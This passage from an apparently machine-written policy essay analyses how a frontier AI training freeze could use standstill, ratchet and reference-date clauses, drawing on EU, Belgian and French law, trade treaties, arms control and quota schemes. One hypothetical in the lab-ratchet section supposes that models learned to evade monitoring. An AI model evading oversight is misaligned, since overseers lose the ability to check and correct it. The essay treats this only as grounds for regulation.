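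The Court relied on the purpose of the agreement, which let member states keep their old restrictions for a while but committed them to removing those restrictions step by step. Reversing a step went against that goal. The Court therefore compared the 2006 law with the conditions that existed "at a given time", rather than with those of 1995. Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom objected that Dereci had been in the country unlawfully. The Court replied that his stay was lawful when he applied and became unlawful only because of the new restriction.

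The word "new" could have supported either reading, so the court relied on the purpose to decide the case. A freeze on frontier AI would normally have a different purpose, since its supporters don't want training restrictions to disappear gradually. A court that followed the same reasoning might give Lab A only a fixed baseline. But if the law described the freeze as a pause that regulators would lift in stages, Lab A could argue that each stage was a step towards free development that lawmakers could not lawfully reverse.

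### Which new restrictions the Court allows

In *Dereci*, the Court called the ban on new obstacles absolute. Two years later, in *Demir* (C-225/12, 2013), it accepted that a state may introduce a new restriction on workers for reasons of public policy, public security or public health, or for another overriding reason in the public interest. The restriction must be suitable for its aim and go no further than necessary.

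Governments have often persuaded the Court that their aim was legitimate and then lost on the last part of the test. In *Dogan* (C-138/13, 2014), Germany defended a language test for foreign spouses as a way to prevent forced marriages and help people integrate. The Court assumed that these reasons were good enough, but rejected the rule because officials turned down everyone who failed to prove basic German, whatever their circumstances. In *Genc* (C-561/14, 2016), it accepted successful integration as a reason but rejected Denmark's rule, which made it harder for children to join a parent who had waited more than two years to apply. In *Yön* (C-123/17, 2018), it also accepted managing migration as a possible reason for a visa requirement.

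If Lab A had a promise with the same exceptions, a regulator could tighten the rules after finding evidence that models were helping people make biological weapons. The public security exception would easily cover that aim. The regulator would have a weaker case if it applied the restriction automatically to every protected model, including one that had passed the relevant tests. But assessing each model individually takes time, and a lab could keep its model running in the meantime. A freeze could let officials impose the restriction first and hear exemption requests afterwards.

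### How trade agreements define the baseline

Trade negotiators usually put the baseline in writing. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact among Pacific countries, takes most of its text from the earlier TPP, as Canada Gazette's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2020) explains. Each country may keep listed rules that treat foreign investors worse than the agreement otherwise permits. It may also amend such a rule if the new version complies with the agreement at least as well as the version that existed "immediately before the amendment" (Global Affairs Canada, *Consolidated TPP Text*). This is a ratchet, because each improvement becomes the standard for the next amendment.

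Viet Nam negotiated a three-year delay before the ratchet applied to it. During that period, it could compare an amended rule with the version in force when the agreement took effect for Viet Nam. The agreement took effect there on 14 January 2019, so the ratchet applied from 14 January 2022, according to WTO Center's *Official letter No. 2538/BCT-DB notes the Ratchet principle* (2022).

Suppose Viet Nam had listed a rule that limited foreigners to 30 percent of a shipping company, raised the limit to 50 percent in 2020, and then wanted to lower it to 40 percent. In 2021 this would have been allowed, because 40 percent is still more generous than the listed 30. In 2023 it would have been a breach, because the limit immediately before the change was 50 percent. Officials who regretted a relaxation therefore had a reason to reverse it before January 2022. A government, like a lab, may rush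 to act before a cut-off date.

Even in those three years, Viet Nam had to give the other countries 90 days' notice before withdrawing a relaxation, and it could not withdraw a benefit from an investor who had taken concrete action in reliance on it. A foreign company that bought 45 percent in 2020 could keep its stake even if Viet Nam restored the 40 percent limit for later buyers.

The CPTPP ratchet has large gaps. Countries can list entire sectors in which they remain free to adopt stricter rules later, but they may not use those rules to force a foreign investor to sell an existing investment because of the investor's nationality. The ratchet also covers only a few obligations, chiefly equal treatment of foreign investors, so it would not stop a country from adopting an AI safety rule that applied equally to domestic and foreign labs.

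Fifteen Asia-Pacific countries used fixed dates in another trade pact, the *Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership Agreement* (World Trade Institute copy, 2020). The agreement defines "existing" as in effect on the day it enters into force, but a clause on intellectual property compares later measures with those in effect on the day of signature. The countries signed in November 2020, and the agreement first took effect in January 2022. A government that weakened its rules in between could treat the weaker version as its baseline under the general definition, but not under the intellectual property clause.

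A treaty to freeze AI development would have the same gap between signature and entry into force. If it forbade countries from weakening their AI safety laws but set the baseline at entry into force, a government could weaken its laws during the gap and then promise not to weaken them further. Setting the baseline at signature would prevent this. Drafters should at least specify the baseline date. The standstill paragraph in the WTO understanding on financial services limits countries to "existing non-conforming measures" without giving one.

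### Belgium's dispute about the reference point

Standstill promises to the public usually come from constitutional and environmental law. Article 23 of the Belgian Constitution, added in 1994, guarantees rights to social security, health, housing and a healthy environment, among others. It contains no standstill clause, but Belgian courts inferred one, reasoning that a state with a duty to realise these rights must not move in the opposite direction. The courts don't let legislators significantly reduce the protection that existing law provides unless the public interest justifies it.

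In *Le principe de standstill en matière de droits fondamentaux*, Isabelle Hachez (2013) divides the standstill test into two steps. A judge first compares the new law with an older one to see whether protection has fallen. If it has, the judge asks whether a public interest justifies the reduction and whether the reduction is proportionate. The outcome can therefore depend on which older law the judge chooses as the base.

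In the *Angelo* case of 2011, Belgium's Council of State chose a recent baseline. In 2008, a Brussels authority had stopped paying for certain aids for disabled people. The judges compared this change not with the 1994 rules but with the rules as amended in 2006, which described such aids as necessary or indispensable. They found a significant reduction and no sign that the authority had made it for a public-interest reason, such as a particular budget constraint, so they annulled the change.

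The Constitutional Court used a much older baseline in April 2013. From the academic year 2010–11, colleges had to put course materials online for students and print them free for those with grants. When lawmakers cut these duties back, opponents relied on an international covenant that commits Belgium to make higher education progressively free. The court noted that the covenant had bound Belgium since 21 July 1983, when colleges had no such duties. It therefore found no breach, without considering how much students had lost since 2010.

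Hachez, who wrote a critical commentary on the ruling with her colleague Xavier Delgrange, calls this the "fixed point" thesis. The thesis fits badly with the idea that the state has to keep moving towards a goal, since lawmakers could undo thirty years of progress without going below the 1983 level. But it had respectable support. Hachez quotes her doctoral supervisor, Hugues Dumont, who wrote in 1996 of a clear regression from the level reached when the rights were enshrined.

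The two rulings rest on different legal texts, which might explain the difference, although Hachez (2012) had already argued in *Le principe de standstill* that the duty comes from the same source in both texts and should work the same way. She also criticised two earlier rulings in which the Constitutional Court did not identify the older law, but assumed that there might have been a reduction and went straight to the reasons for it.

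### Small reductions and changing prices

Belgian judges rarely find a breach of standstill. According to Hachez, they found none between October 2006 and September 2011, and she doubts that public authorities complied throughout that period. She attributes the result to the requirement that a reduction in protection be significant, which lets a judge end a case by finding that it isn't. The Constitutional Court repeated this requirement in August 2020, in a ruling that Hachez (2020) quotes in *Standstill et (im)possible baisse des pensions?*.

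The requirement also lets small reductions add up. Suppose lawmakers reduce protection by 5 percent ten times, and judges compare each new law only with the one just before it. No single step looks significant, but only about 60 percent of the original protection remains. A fixed baseline would show the full loss, and so would a true ratchet, which compares each law with the highest level so far. In 2012, the European Committee of Social Rights considered the combined effect of a series of Greek pension cuts.

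During a freeze, a regulator could raise a compute ceiling by 5 percent every month. After a year the ceiling would be 80 percent higher, although no single increase would have attracted much attention.

Protection can also change while the rule stays the same. A fee fixed in francs, for example, falls by half in real terms when prices double. In a 2007 case about college fees, Belgium's Constitutional Court held that the country's standstill duty didn't forbid all fee increases after 1983, and that lawmakers could take account of the cost of living, national output and average income.

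This problem is severe for compute ceilings, because more efficient training allows more capable models under the same ceiling. The public is then less well protected, but a non-regression clause that refers to the ceiling has not been breached because the law has not changed. A clause that refers to capability would require the regulator to keep lowering the ceiling as training becomes more efficient. A lab that had been promised a standstill on the ceiling would call each reduction a breach. Drafters need to decide whether "no worse" refers to the compute ceiling or to the protection it provides.

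### France and the limits on future legislators

Under a 2016 French law, environmental protection may only improve constantly, in light of current scientific and technical knowledge. The rule binds ministers when they write regulations. In December 2017, for example, France's highest administrative court annulled part of a decree that had exempted some sports and leisure facilities from environmental assessment.

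France's non-regression principle doesn't bind Parliament in the same way, because a later ordinary law can change an earlier one. The Constitutional Council reviews such laws under the Charter for the Environment, which has constitutional force. The Council lets Parliament limit the right to a healthy environment for a constitutional or public-interest reason, if the limit is proportionate.

Two French rulings on neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides harmful to bees, show that the legality of weakening a protection can depend on whether the change is temporary and limited to a defined problem. France banned the chemicals in 2018. In 2020, after disease had damaged the sugar beet crop, Parliament allowed exemptions for beet seeds until 1 July 2023, and the Constitutional Council upheld the law. In August 2025, the Council struck down a broader exemption that was not restricted to particular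 crops and had no comparable time limit.

A non-regression clause that Congress wrote into a freeze would have the same weakness as the French law. It would stop the agency running the freeze from raising the ceiling on its own, but a later Congress could raise it by passing a new law. The clause may still be worth having, because a vote in Congress is public and slow, while an agency might give way to industry pressure in a technical guideline. Stronger protection would require a constitutional amendment or a treaty, though states can withdraw from most treaties.

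### Escazú and the EU-UK trade agreement

The Escazú Agreement of 2018 covers access to environmental information, public participation and justice in Latin America and the Caribbean. It lists non-regression and progressive realisation among its guiding principles, but sets no date from which to measure regression. Another article preserves more favourable rights in present or future national law. Together, these suggest that later improvements count toward the baseline, although a principle gives a court much less guidance than a rule with a stated baseline would.

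In their trade agreement, the EU and the United Kingdom each promise not to reduce their labour and environmental protection below the level in place at the end of 2020, when Britain's transition out of the EU ended. The promise covers only reductions that affect trade or investment between them. If Britain improved a protection in 2023 and removed the improvement in 2026, it would normally still comply, because the protection would be back at its 2020 level.

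Separately, the two sides also agreed that if one raises its standards, the other doesn't, and the difference materially affects trade, the first may take measures to rebalance the relationship, subject to arbitration. If an AI freeze included a similar rule, a country that tightened its limits could restrict imports of AI services from one that stayed at the original baseline, without accusing it of breaking the treaty.

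### A ratchet for the labs

Suppose a freeze takes effect with a reference date of 1 July 2027 and lets Lab A post-train its protected model with up to 10^23 FLOP, as in the draft treaty on superintelligence. In 2028, the regulator raises the allowance to 10^24. In 2029, evaluators find that post-training at that scale has taught several models to evade monitoring, and the regulator wants to lower the allowance.

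| New allowance | Fixed baseline for labs | Ratchet for labs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Allowed, since it is above the original 10^23 | Breach, since it is below 10^24 |
| 3 × 10^22 FLOP | Breach | Breach |

Under the ratchet, the regulator cannot return even to a rule that Lab A accepted at the start. A fixed baseline lets the regulator return to that rule but not adopt a stricter one, which is also dangerous if the drafters underestimated the risk in 2027. Both promises need an exception for new evidence to be safe.

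Labs have a reasonable argument for a ratchet. If the regulator can reverse a relaxation whenever it likes, a company won't spend $1 billion on equipment that is useful only under the milder rule. The public then gets little of the benefit the relaxation was meant to bring. Officials could also use the threat of reversal to extract favours from a lab.

This argument supports protecting only the companies that have spent money. The clause that Viet Nam accepted for its first three years would largely satisfy it. If Lab A had begun a post-training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP under the 2028 rule, it could finish that run, while everyone else would have to obey the new limit. Even this protection goes too far if the run is itself dangerous, in which case the regulator could stop it and reimburse Lab A for its wasted costs. That would be better than leaving a dangerous allowance in place for everybody.

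### A ratchet for the public

The main argument for protecting the public with a ratchet is that a ceiling set too high is harder to correct than one set too low. If the regulator sets the ceiling too low, it can raise it the next year, though a year's benefits are lost. If it sets the ceiling too high, a lab may train a dangerous model, and lowering the ceiling afterwards doesn't remove the model or any stolen copies. Labs also have more money and a more concentrated interest than the public, so they are likely to keep asking for a higher ceiling until a sympathetic government agrees. With a ratchet, they have to win more than one such argument.

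Nobody yet knows which rules protect the public best. A strict ratchet would stop even one lab from training above the ceiling in a secure facility to test a new monitoring method, even if the results would make every later model safer.

Hachez's work suggests a way to allow such trials. She thinks a judge should ask whether a reduction in protection is significant only when lawmakers change how they protect a right, not when they simply protect it less. Under a freeze, this would let a regulator raise a compute ceiling in exchange for continuous outside monitoring, and a court would judge the two changes together. If the regulator raised the ceiling without adding another safeguard, even a small increase would count as a breach. The court would still need expert evidence on whether the monitoring made up for the higher ceiling, and experts may well disagree.

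### Why ratchets discourage experiments

A regulator will be more reluctant to try a milder rule if it can't return to the stricter one. Suppose a regulator looking ten years ahead is considering a higher ceiling. The change is equally likely to bring a net benefit of $10 billion a year or a net loss of $15 billion a year, and the regulator will know which after one year.

If the regulator can reverse a failed trial, the expected result is half of $100 billion minus half of $15 billion, a gain of $42.5 billion. Under a ratchet for labs, a failed trial would continue for all ten years, so the expected result is half of $100 billion minus half of $150 billion, a loss of $25 billion. A sensible regulator would hold the trial only if it could reverse a failure, so under the ratchet the labs would lose a relaxation that they might otherwise have had.

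A ratchet for the public forbids trial relaxations and also discourages trial restrictions. An agency that could never withdraw a new testing requirement might not introduce it until it was certain, and labs would fight a permanent rule much harder than a six-month one.

We can't judge from the Turkish cases how strong this effect is, because court records cover relaxations that governments made and not those that cautious officials decided against. The Netherlands and Austria also relaxed their rules before the Court had ruled that they could not reverse such changes, whereas a lab regulator would know about the ratchet from the start.

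The calculation assumes that the losses stop when the trial ends. But a frontier model trained during the trial may leak, or may already have helped to build its successor, and the losses would then continue after regulators lower the ceiling again. In that case, a trial differs less from a permanent relaxation than it seems to. Regulators could preserve the difference by keeping trial models inside secure facilities and forbidding labs to publish the weights.

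### Drafting answers

A sunset clause makes a relaxation expire on a set date. If the law that raises the ceiling to 10^24 FLOP also returns it to 10^23 after twelve months, Lab A had only a temporary permission and can hardly call its end a new restriction. A court that looked only at the conditions in force the day before the expiry might disagree, so the standstill clause should state that the expiry of a temporary rule doesn't count as tightening. The clause should also cover postponements, because a ratchet might otherwise turn a delay like the Digital Omnibus into a permanent right to the later date.

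Lawmakers can also limit how long the promise lasts. Peru signs "stability agreements" with investors, typically promising to keep the existing income tax regime for a specified period. A promise to Lab A might last 18 months, which would cover most of a model's commercial life. Promising an AI company ten years of unchanged rules would be unreasonable because the frontier moves noticeably in six months.

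An emergency exception has to take effect quickly. The 90 days' notice that Viet Nam had to give its partners would be far too long for a freeze, since the US government acted against Fable 5 three days after its release. With advance notice, Lab A would also know how long it had to use the milder rule. The regulator should be able to tighten the rules at once, for perhaps 90 days, and then have to justify the change or let it lapse. METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment of Anthropic, so 90 days would leave just enough time for an independent study of similar size.

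Without conditions, the exception could make the promise worthless. One useful condition comes from Belgian practice, where, as Hachez stresses, an authority must have weighed its reasons while preparing the measure and can't invent them later in court. An AI regulator could be required to record its evidence on the day it acts, under seal if publishing it would help other labs copy a dangerous method. A court could then ask, as the Court of Justice does, whether a less restrictive measure would have been enough.

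Drafters may prefer not to promise a standstill on rules for some dangers. In the CPTPP, governments listed the sectors in which they wanted to stay free to adopt stricter rules. A freeze could similarly list help with biological weapons, evasion of human control and automated AI research. The regulator could then tighten the rules on these dangers whenever the evidence changed, while a lab would still have a standstill promise on matters such as reporting duties and fees, where breaking the promise would cost money.

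## How treaties and quota schemes treated latecomers

A standstill clause doesn't help Lab C, which had no position to protect on the reference date. Whether Lab C can train a frontier model depends on what the freeze allows latecomers to do. The same question arose under two arms treaties, an environmental treaty, American fishery rules and the European carbon market. Their reference dates range from well before the agreement to about a decade after it.

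| Scheme | Reference date | Agreed or announced | Rules began to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 January 1967 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 |
| SALT I, unfinished missile launchers | 26 May 1972 | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 |
| SALT I, new missile launchers | 1 July 1972 | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 |
| Montreal Protocol, industrial countries | 1986 | 16 September 1987 | 1 July 1989 |
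| Montreal Protocol, developing countries | Average of 1995 to 1997 | 16 September 1987 | 1 July 1999 |
| Pacific trawl fishery | 6 November 2003 | 9 January 2004 | January 2011 |
| EU carbon market, third phase | 30 June 2011 | 23 April 2009 | 1 January 2013 |

### Nuclear status and India

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France qualified, as did China, which had first tested a device 26 months before the cutoff. These five may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member gives up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

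The reference date fell 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could qualify by rushing a test after reading the final text. The treaty also made no allowance for unfinished work. By 1964, India had a plant for extracting plutonium and scientists who wanted to build a bomb, so its position was roughly like that of Lab B, with its half-trained model.

The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The list of votes published by the IAEA shows that India and France abstained, although France stood to gain a permanent privilege. South Africa voted in favour, later built six bombs in secret, and dismantled them before joining in 1991.

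India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, seven years too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, so Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls. After India and Pakistan held tests in 1998, the UN Security Council declared that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. In 2008, the Suppliers Group let its members sell India civilian nuclear technology, and India agreed to put more of its reactors under inspection. India had kept its weapons and regained most of the trade 34 years after its first test, but it still lacked the legal status. Changing the treaty's date to admit India would be difficult because any amendment needs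 the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states.

Exclusion worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. American security guarantees also led some countries not to build them, so the treaty was only part of the reason. But the treaty didn't limit how many weapons the five permitted nuclear powers could build, and the world's stock of warheads grew from roughly 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. A freeze that listed the permitted companies without setting a ceiling would likewise leave those companies free to expand.

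### Unfinished missile launchers

The Interim Agreement from SALT I, the first round of arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, barred both countries from starting new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The delegations also had to deal with Lab B's problem. They agreed that each side could complete any launcher "under active construction" on the day of signature, 26 May (Federation of American Scientists, *Agreed Statements Regarding the Interim Agreement*).

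A launcher begun in June 1972 would have been started too late to qualify for the permission to finish, but before the ban on new starts took effect. To close this gap, the delegations agreed that both countries would observe the limits from the day of signature, months before the agreement entered into force.

The rule for submarine launchers was more flexible. Either side could add some by retiring the same number of older launchers, and both could modernise existing launchers within size limits, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The negotiators agreed that neither side could enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent.

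The arrangement caused several disputes. In 1973, American intelligence spotted new silos. The Soviets said they were launch-control posts, and the Americans eventually accepted this. In 1976, the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers, which it had agreed to do in exchange for new ones on submarines.

The unequal baseline caused a longer argument. According to *SALT Treaties*, the Soviet Union had 2,348 land- and sea-based missiles and the United States had 1,710. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the Soviet lead in land-based missiles as a problem for Washington, because some allies relied on American missiles for their defence. But the Soviets were adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to Russian Life (2007), so five more years at that rate would have added another 1,000. The American *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972)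 defended the freeze on these grounds, but admitted that the Soviets might not have planned to build more.

The freeze also did not limit warheads, and the United States was about to increase the number on its Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100. Congress still insisted that the next agreement set equal limits for both countries, and in 1974 the two countries' leaders agreed on equal totals. The United States, which had fewer missiles, had apparently accepted an unequal freeze only because it would last five years.

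Countries outside the agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union were free to keep building submarines. The Soviet Union claimed the right to add submarines of its own if Britain or France exceeded the number they had or were building on the day the agreement was signed, and the United States rejected the claim. A freeze on AI development between the United States and China would face the same argument about labs in allied countries.

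### A later baseline for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Industrial countries had to hold their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, and later phase it out. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait another ten years. Its baseline would then be its average consumption from 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower.

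The Montreal Protocol's rules on CFCs gave poorer countries both room to increase their consumption and a reason to do so. For a country of 800 million people, the cap was 240,000 tonnes a year, about a fifth of world production at the time, so it hardly limited anyone. Every extra tonne used between 1995 and 1997 also raised a country's later allowance. Consumption in China and India grew considerably before those baseline years, though demand for refrigerators would have increased it anyway.

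China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first, because they wanted money and technology to help them replace ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990, the members created a fund with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if large countries such as these joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also banned members from trading the chemicals with non-members, which penalised countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, whereas India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

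The Montreal Protocol included a clause for unfinished factories, which negotiators wrote with the Soviet Union's five-year plan in mind. A country could add a factory's output to its 1986 baseline if it had begun or contracted for the factory before 16 September 1987, provided for it in national legislation before 1 January 1987, and finished it by the end of 1990. A similar clause for Lab B would require proof that its training run had started, a plan dated too early to have been invented to qualify for the exemption, and a deadline for finishing.

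The Montreal Protocol is a less reassuring precedent for AI than its success suggests. Damage to the ozone layer builds up tonne by tonne, so giving small users an extra decade did limited harm. A single dangerous AI model could do serious harm, and a country with a ten-year delay could train it. Another difference is that CFC makers had substitutes to sell. The delay also led to smuggling. In the 1990s, traders brought new CFCs into the United States from countries that could still make them, often labelled as recycled. The AI equivalent would be a foreign model with a false training date.

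### Boats that arrived after the control date

American fishery managers often publish a control date when they begin to consider limiting who can fish in a fishery. The notice warns that anyone who starts fishing there after that date may not have a right to continue. It doesn't bind the managers, who can later choose another date or drop the plan. An AI agency could publish a similar warning while Congress was still debating a freeze, which would reduce the rush to start development before the freeze and weaken later claims of surprise.

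Control dates can become outdated before quotas take effect. For trawlers off the Pacific coast, the control date was 6 November 2003, but individual quotas didn't begin until January 2011. Companies that had caught or processed more whiting after the control date sued. In 2011, a federal judge ruled that the fisheries agency should have considered the later years, because the governing statute requires it to take account of present participation. The agency did so, kept the old dates, and won on appeal in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker* (2016).

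The same appeals court had already upheld a rule with a shorter gap in *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (1996). The 1993 rule, for Alaskan halibut and sablefish, counted catches only from 1988 to 1990. The judges thought this pushed the limits of what was reasonable but accepted it, partly because counting later years would have encouraged more people to invest in a fishery that already had too many boats.

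Seven years is far too long for AI. Seven years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-3. A control date for labs would probably need to expire after about a year if no law had been passed, or companies would stop taking it seriously.

### Europe's reserve for new factories

The EU's emissions trading scheme gives factories many of their emission allowances free, based largely on past production. A new factory has no past production, so from 2013 to 2020 the EU set aside 5 percent of all allowances for new entrants. A factory counted as new if it received its first emissions permit after 30 June 2011. An existing factory could also draw on this reserve if it expanded its capacity by at least 10 percent, but only for the expansion.

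In the scheme's early years, each country ran its own reserve. Critics complained that free permits for newcomers could reward building coal plants, which need more permits than gas plants, and that owners had a reason to keep plants open because they would lose their permits by closing them. Germany let a company that replaced an old plant carry its permits over to the new one for four years.

The later reserve held more permits than newcomers needed. Lawmakers took up to 300 million permits from it to subsidise carbon capture and renewable energy, and newcomers claimed less than half of what remained. Those who got nothing from the reserve could still buy permits on the open market.

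### Excluding Lab C

The argument for excluding latecomers is that it limits the number of developers who can make a dangerous mistake. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* makes the same argument in its preamble, which says that the spread of nuclear weapons would make nuclear war more likely. Suppose each frontier developer has an independent 2 percent chance a year of losing control of a dangerous model or having it stolen. The chance of at least one such incident a year is 9.6 percent with five developers and 18.3 percent with ten. The true figures are unknown, and a lab without competitors might become more careful or less so.

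An excluded company, unlike India, can move. Lab C could relocate with its researchers to a country outside the freeze, and that country would have little reason to join. China counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it had tested before the reference date. Had that date been 1 January 1964, China would have been excluded, as India was. If a freeze protected only developers that had reached a certain capability by its reference date, moving the date by the few months that separate American and Chinese labs could determine whether China's best developers were included.

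### Letting Lab C catch up

Under this option, anyone may train models up to the frontier as it stood on the reference date, but not beyond it. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's later baseline, a fixed ceiling gives latecomers no reason to inflate their numbers. This option would probably appeal most to countries whose labs are behind.

Letting latecomers catch up creates a safety problem because catching up gets cheaper. If training efficiency keeps improving about sixfold a year, a run that costs $1 billion on the reference date costs about $170 million a year later, $28 million after two years and less than $5 million after three. Hundreds of companies could then afford a model as capable as Lab A's. Each would stay within the permitted capability, but a regulator that can place evaluators inside six labs can't place them inside 600. A right to catch up therefore needs conditions, such as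 outside testing and secure storage of the weights, which would impose the same fixed costs that critics of AI regulation object to.

### Reserving a share

Suppose a freeze lets developers use a combined 10^27 operations a year for approved frontier training and reserves 5 percent for newcomers. The reserve is 5 × 10^25 operations, enough for one run of that size or five runs of 10^25. Regulators would know the maximum number of entrants in advance and could choose the applicants with the best safety plans instead of those who filed first.

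Incumbents would try to use the reserve too. In a 2015 American auction of radio spectrum, two small companies claimed $3.3 billion in discounts meant for small businesses. The Federal Communications Commission refused the discounts after finding that Dish Network, a large satellite company, effectively controlled both. A rule for Lab C would need to cover who supplies its money, chips and staff as well as who owns its shares. Europe's 10 percent test is also a reason to be careful with expansions, because otherwise Lab A could count a larger run as a new one.

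### Buying or inheriting a protected position

Lab C might also buy Lab A's position, as fishing companies buy quota. The number of developers stays the same only if the seller stops development. SALT I similarly let each side trade old launchers for new ones, but the Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 old launchers, even though satellites could observe them. Satellites can't confirm that a lab has deleted its copies of a model's weights, so regulators would have to rely on access logs and on inspections of the seller's data centers.

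Tradable rights become valuable, and their owners lobby to keep them. To limit this, the American fisheries statute treats a fishing quota as a permit that the government can revoke without compensation. A freeze could include the same provision.

A freeze also needs a rule for labs that split or merge. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia inherited its nuclear status, while Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states and sent the warheads on their territory to Russia. If half of Lab A's staff left to form a new company, a rule allowing only one of the two companies to keep Lab A's protected status would stop the number of protected labs from growing. If Lab A and Lab B merged, the combined company should probably count as one protected lab, not two it could later sell separately.

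### One rule with no exemption

A freeze could treat Labs A, B and C identically by applying its limit to existing models as well as new ones. India's behaviour is some evidence that states value equal treatment. It refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades because it considered the treaty discriminatory, but it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for everybody, and destroyed the stockpile it had declared.

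Equal treatment doesn't bring in the states with the most to lose. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons for all its members, but no nuclear-armed country has joined. The United States and the Soviet Union, however, had already agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons before the Chemical Weapons Convention was complete. If Lab A's customers depend on its model, the government that hosts Lab A may refuse a freeze that would withdraw the model.

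The table applies all four tests to the five options. The entries are judgments based on the cases.

| Option | Safety | Competition | Evasion | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Fewest developers | Protected labs face no new rivals | Lab C moves abroad or sells itself to a protected lab | States without a protected lab gain little by joining |
| Catching up | More developers each year, below a known ceiling | The leaders' advantage shrinks | Labs understate their models' capability | Attractive to states that are behind |
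| Reserved share | The size of the reserve limits entry | A few new rivals | Incumbents control supposed newcomers | Attractive if foreign labs can apply |
| Buying a position | Stable only if sellers stop | Open to rich newcomers | Sellers keep copies of their models | Poorer states may object to the price |
| One rule for all | Fewest dangerous models if everyone obeys | Equal, but customers lose current models | Owners hide old models | Fair to latecomers, costly for leaders |

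### Whether a freeze entrenches incumbents

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has made the best-known accusation that AI safety rules protect large companies. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering for "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to its own advantage, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks told him and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves. He argued in the post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and didn't need the same evaluators to police competitors behind them.

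He objected to the cost of Amodei's November plan. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he wrote that audits and assessments are fixed costs that big labs can absorb but small companies with many custom models can't. The arithmetic partly supports him. A $10 million annual audit would take half of Lab C's $20 million in revenue in 2028, but only 0.1 percent of the revenue of a lab that earns $10 billion.

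Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers to entry to protect their position (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, objected to rules written by a small group of commercially aligned companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

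The best precedent for the critics is American aviation. According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new trunk airline in 40 years. Under the law the Board administered, an airline got its routes automatically if it had operated continuously from a reference date, 14 May 1938, until the law took effect that August. A later company had to prove that the public needed it. Between 1950 and 1974, the Board received 79 applications from new airlines and granted none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control and charged much lower fares. Congress ended the system in 1978. A freeze that excluded Lab C and let a regulator decide when to admit it could easily develop in the same way.

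Supporters of regulation have several replies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that simple rules with thresholds can protect startups, and existing state laws do use revenue thresholds. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. If they are right, exempting small companies would reduce safety. Amodei argues for legislation on the grounds that only a legal duty can ensure that every company complies. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also presents his proposals as a minimum and opposes broad federal pre-emption.

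Sacks complained that Anthropic was lobbying for rules that start at 10^25 operations and would cover many smaller companies, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. He added that a startup that fine-tuned an open model of that size would presumably inherit all the duties. The article argues that a threshold of 10^27 would be enough, because frontier models such as Claude use about that much compute. But that threshold would have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026, which by Kaplan's account took less than a tenth as much. The objection about fine-tuning is stronger, and lawmakers could address it with a rule like the EU's, which makes a company that modifies a model responsible only for its modification.

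Most of this argument concerns audits and licences, not a freeze. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable in an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A freeze could hurt the leading companies most, because they would be unable to improve while others caught up. But it would entrench them if it let them keep selling models that no newcomer could match. Which of these would happen depends mainly on how the law treats Lab C, not on whether Amodei is sincere.

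### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement

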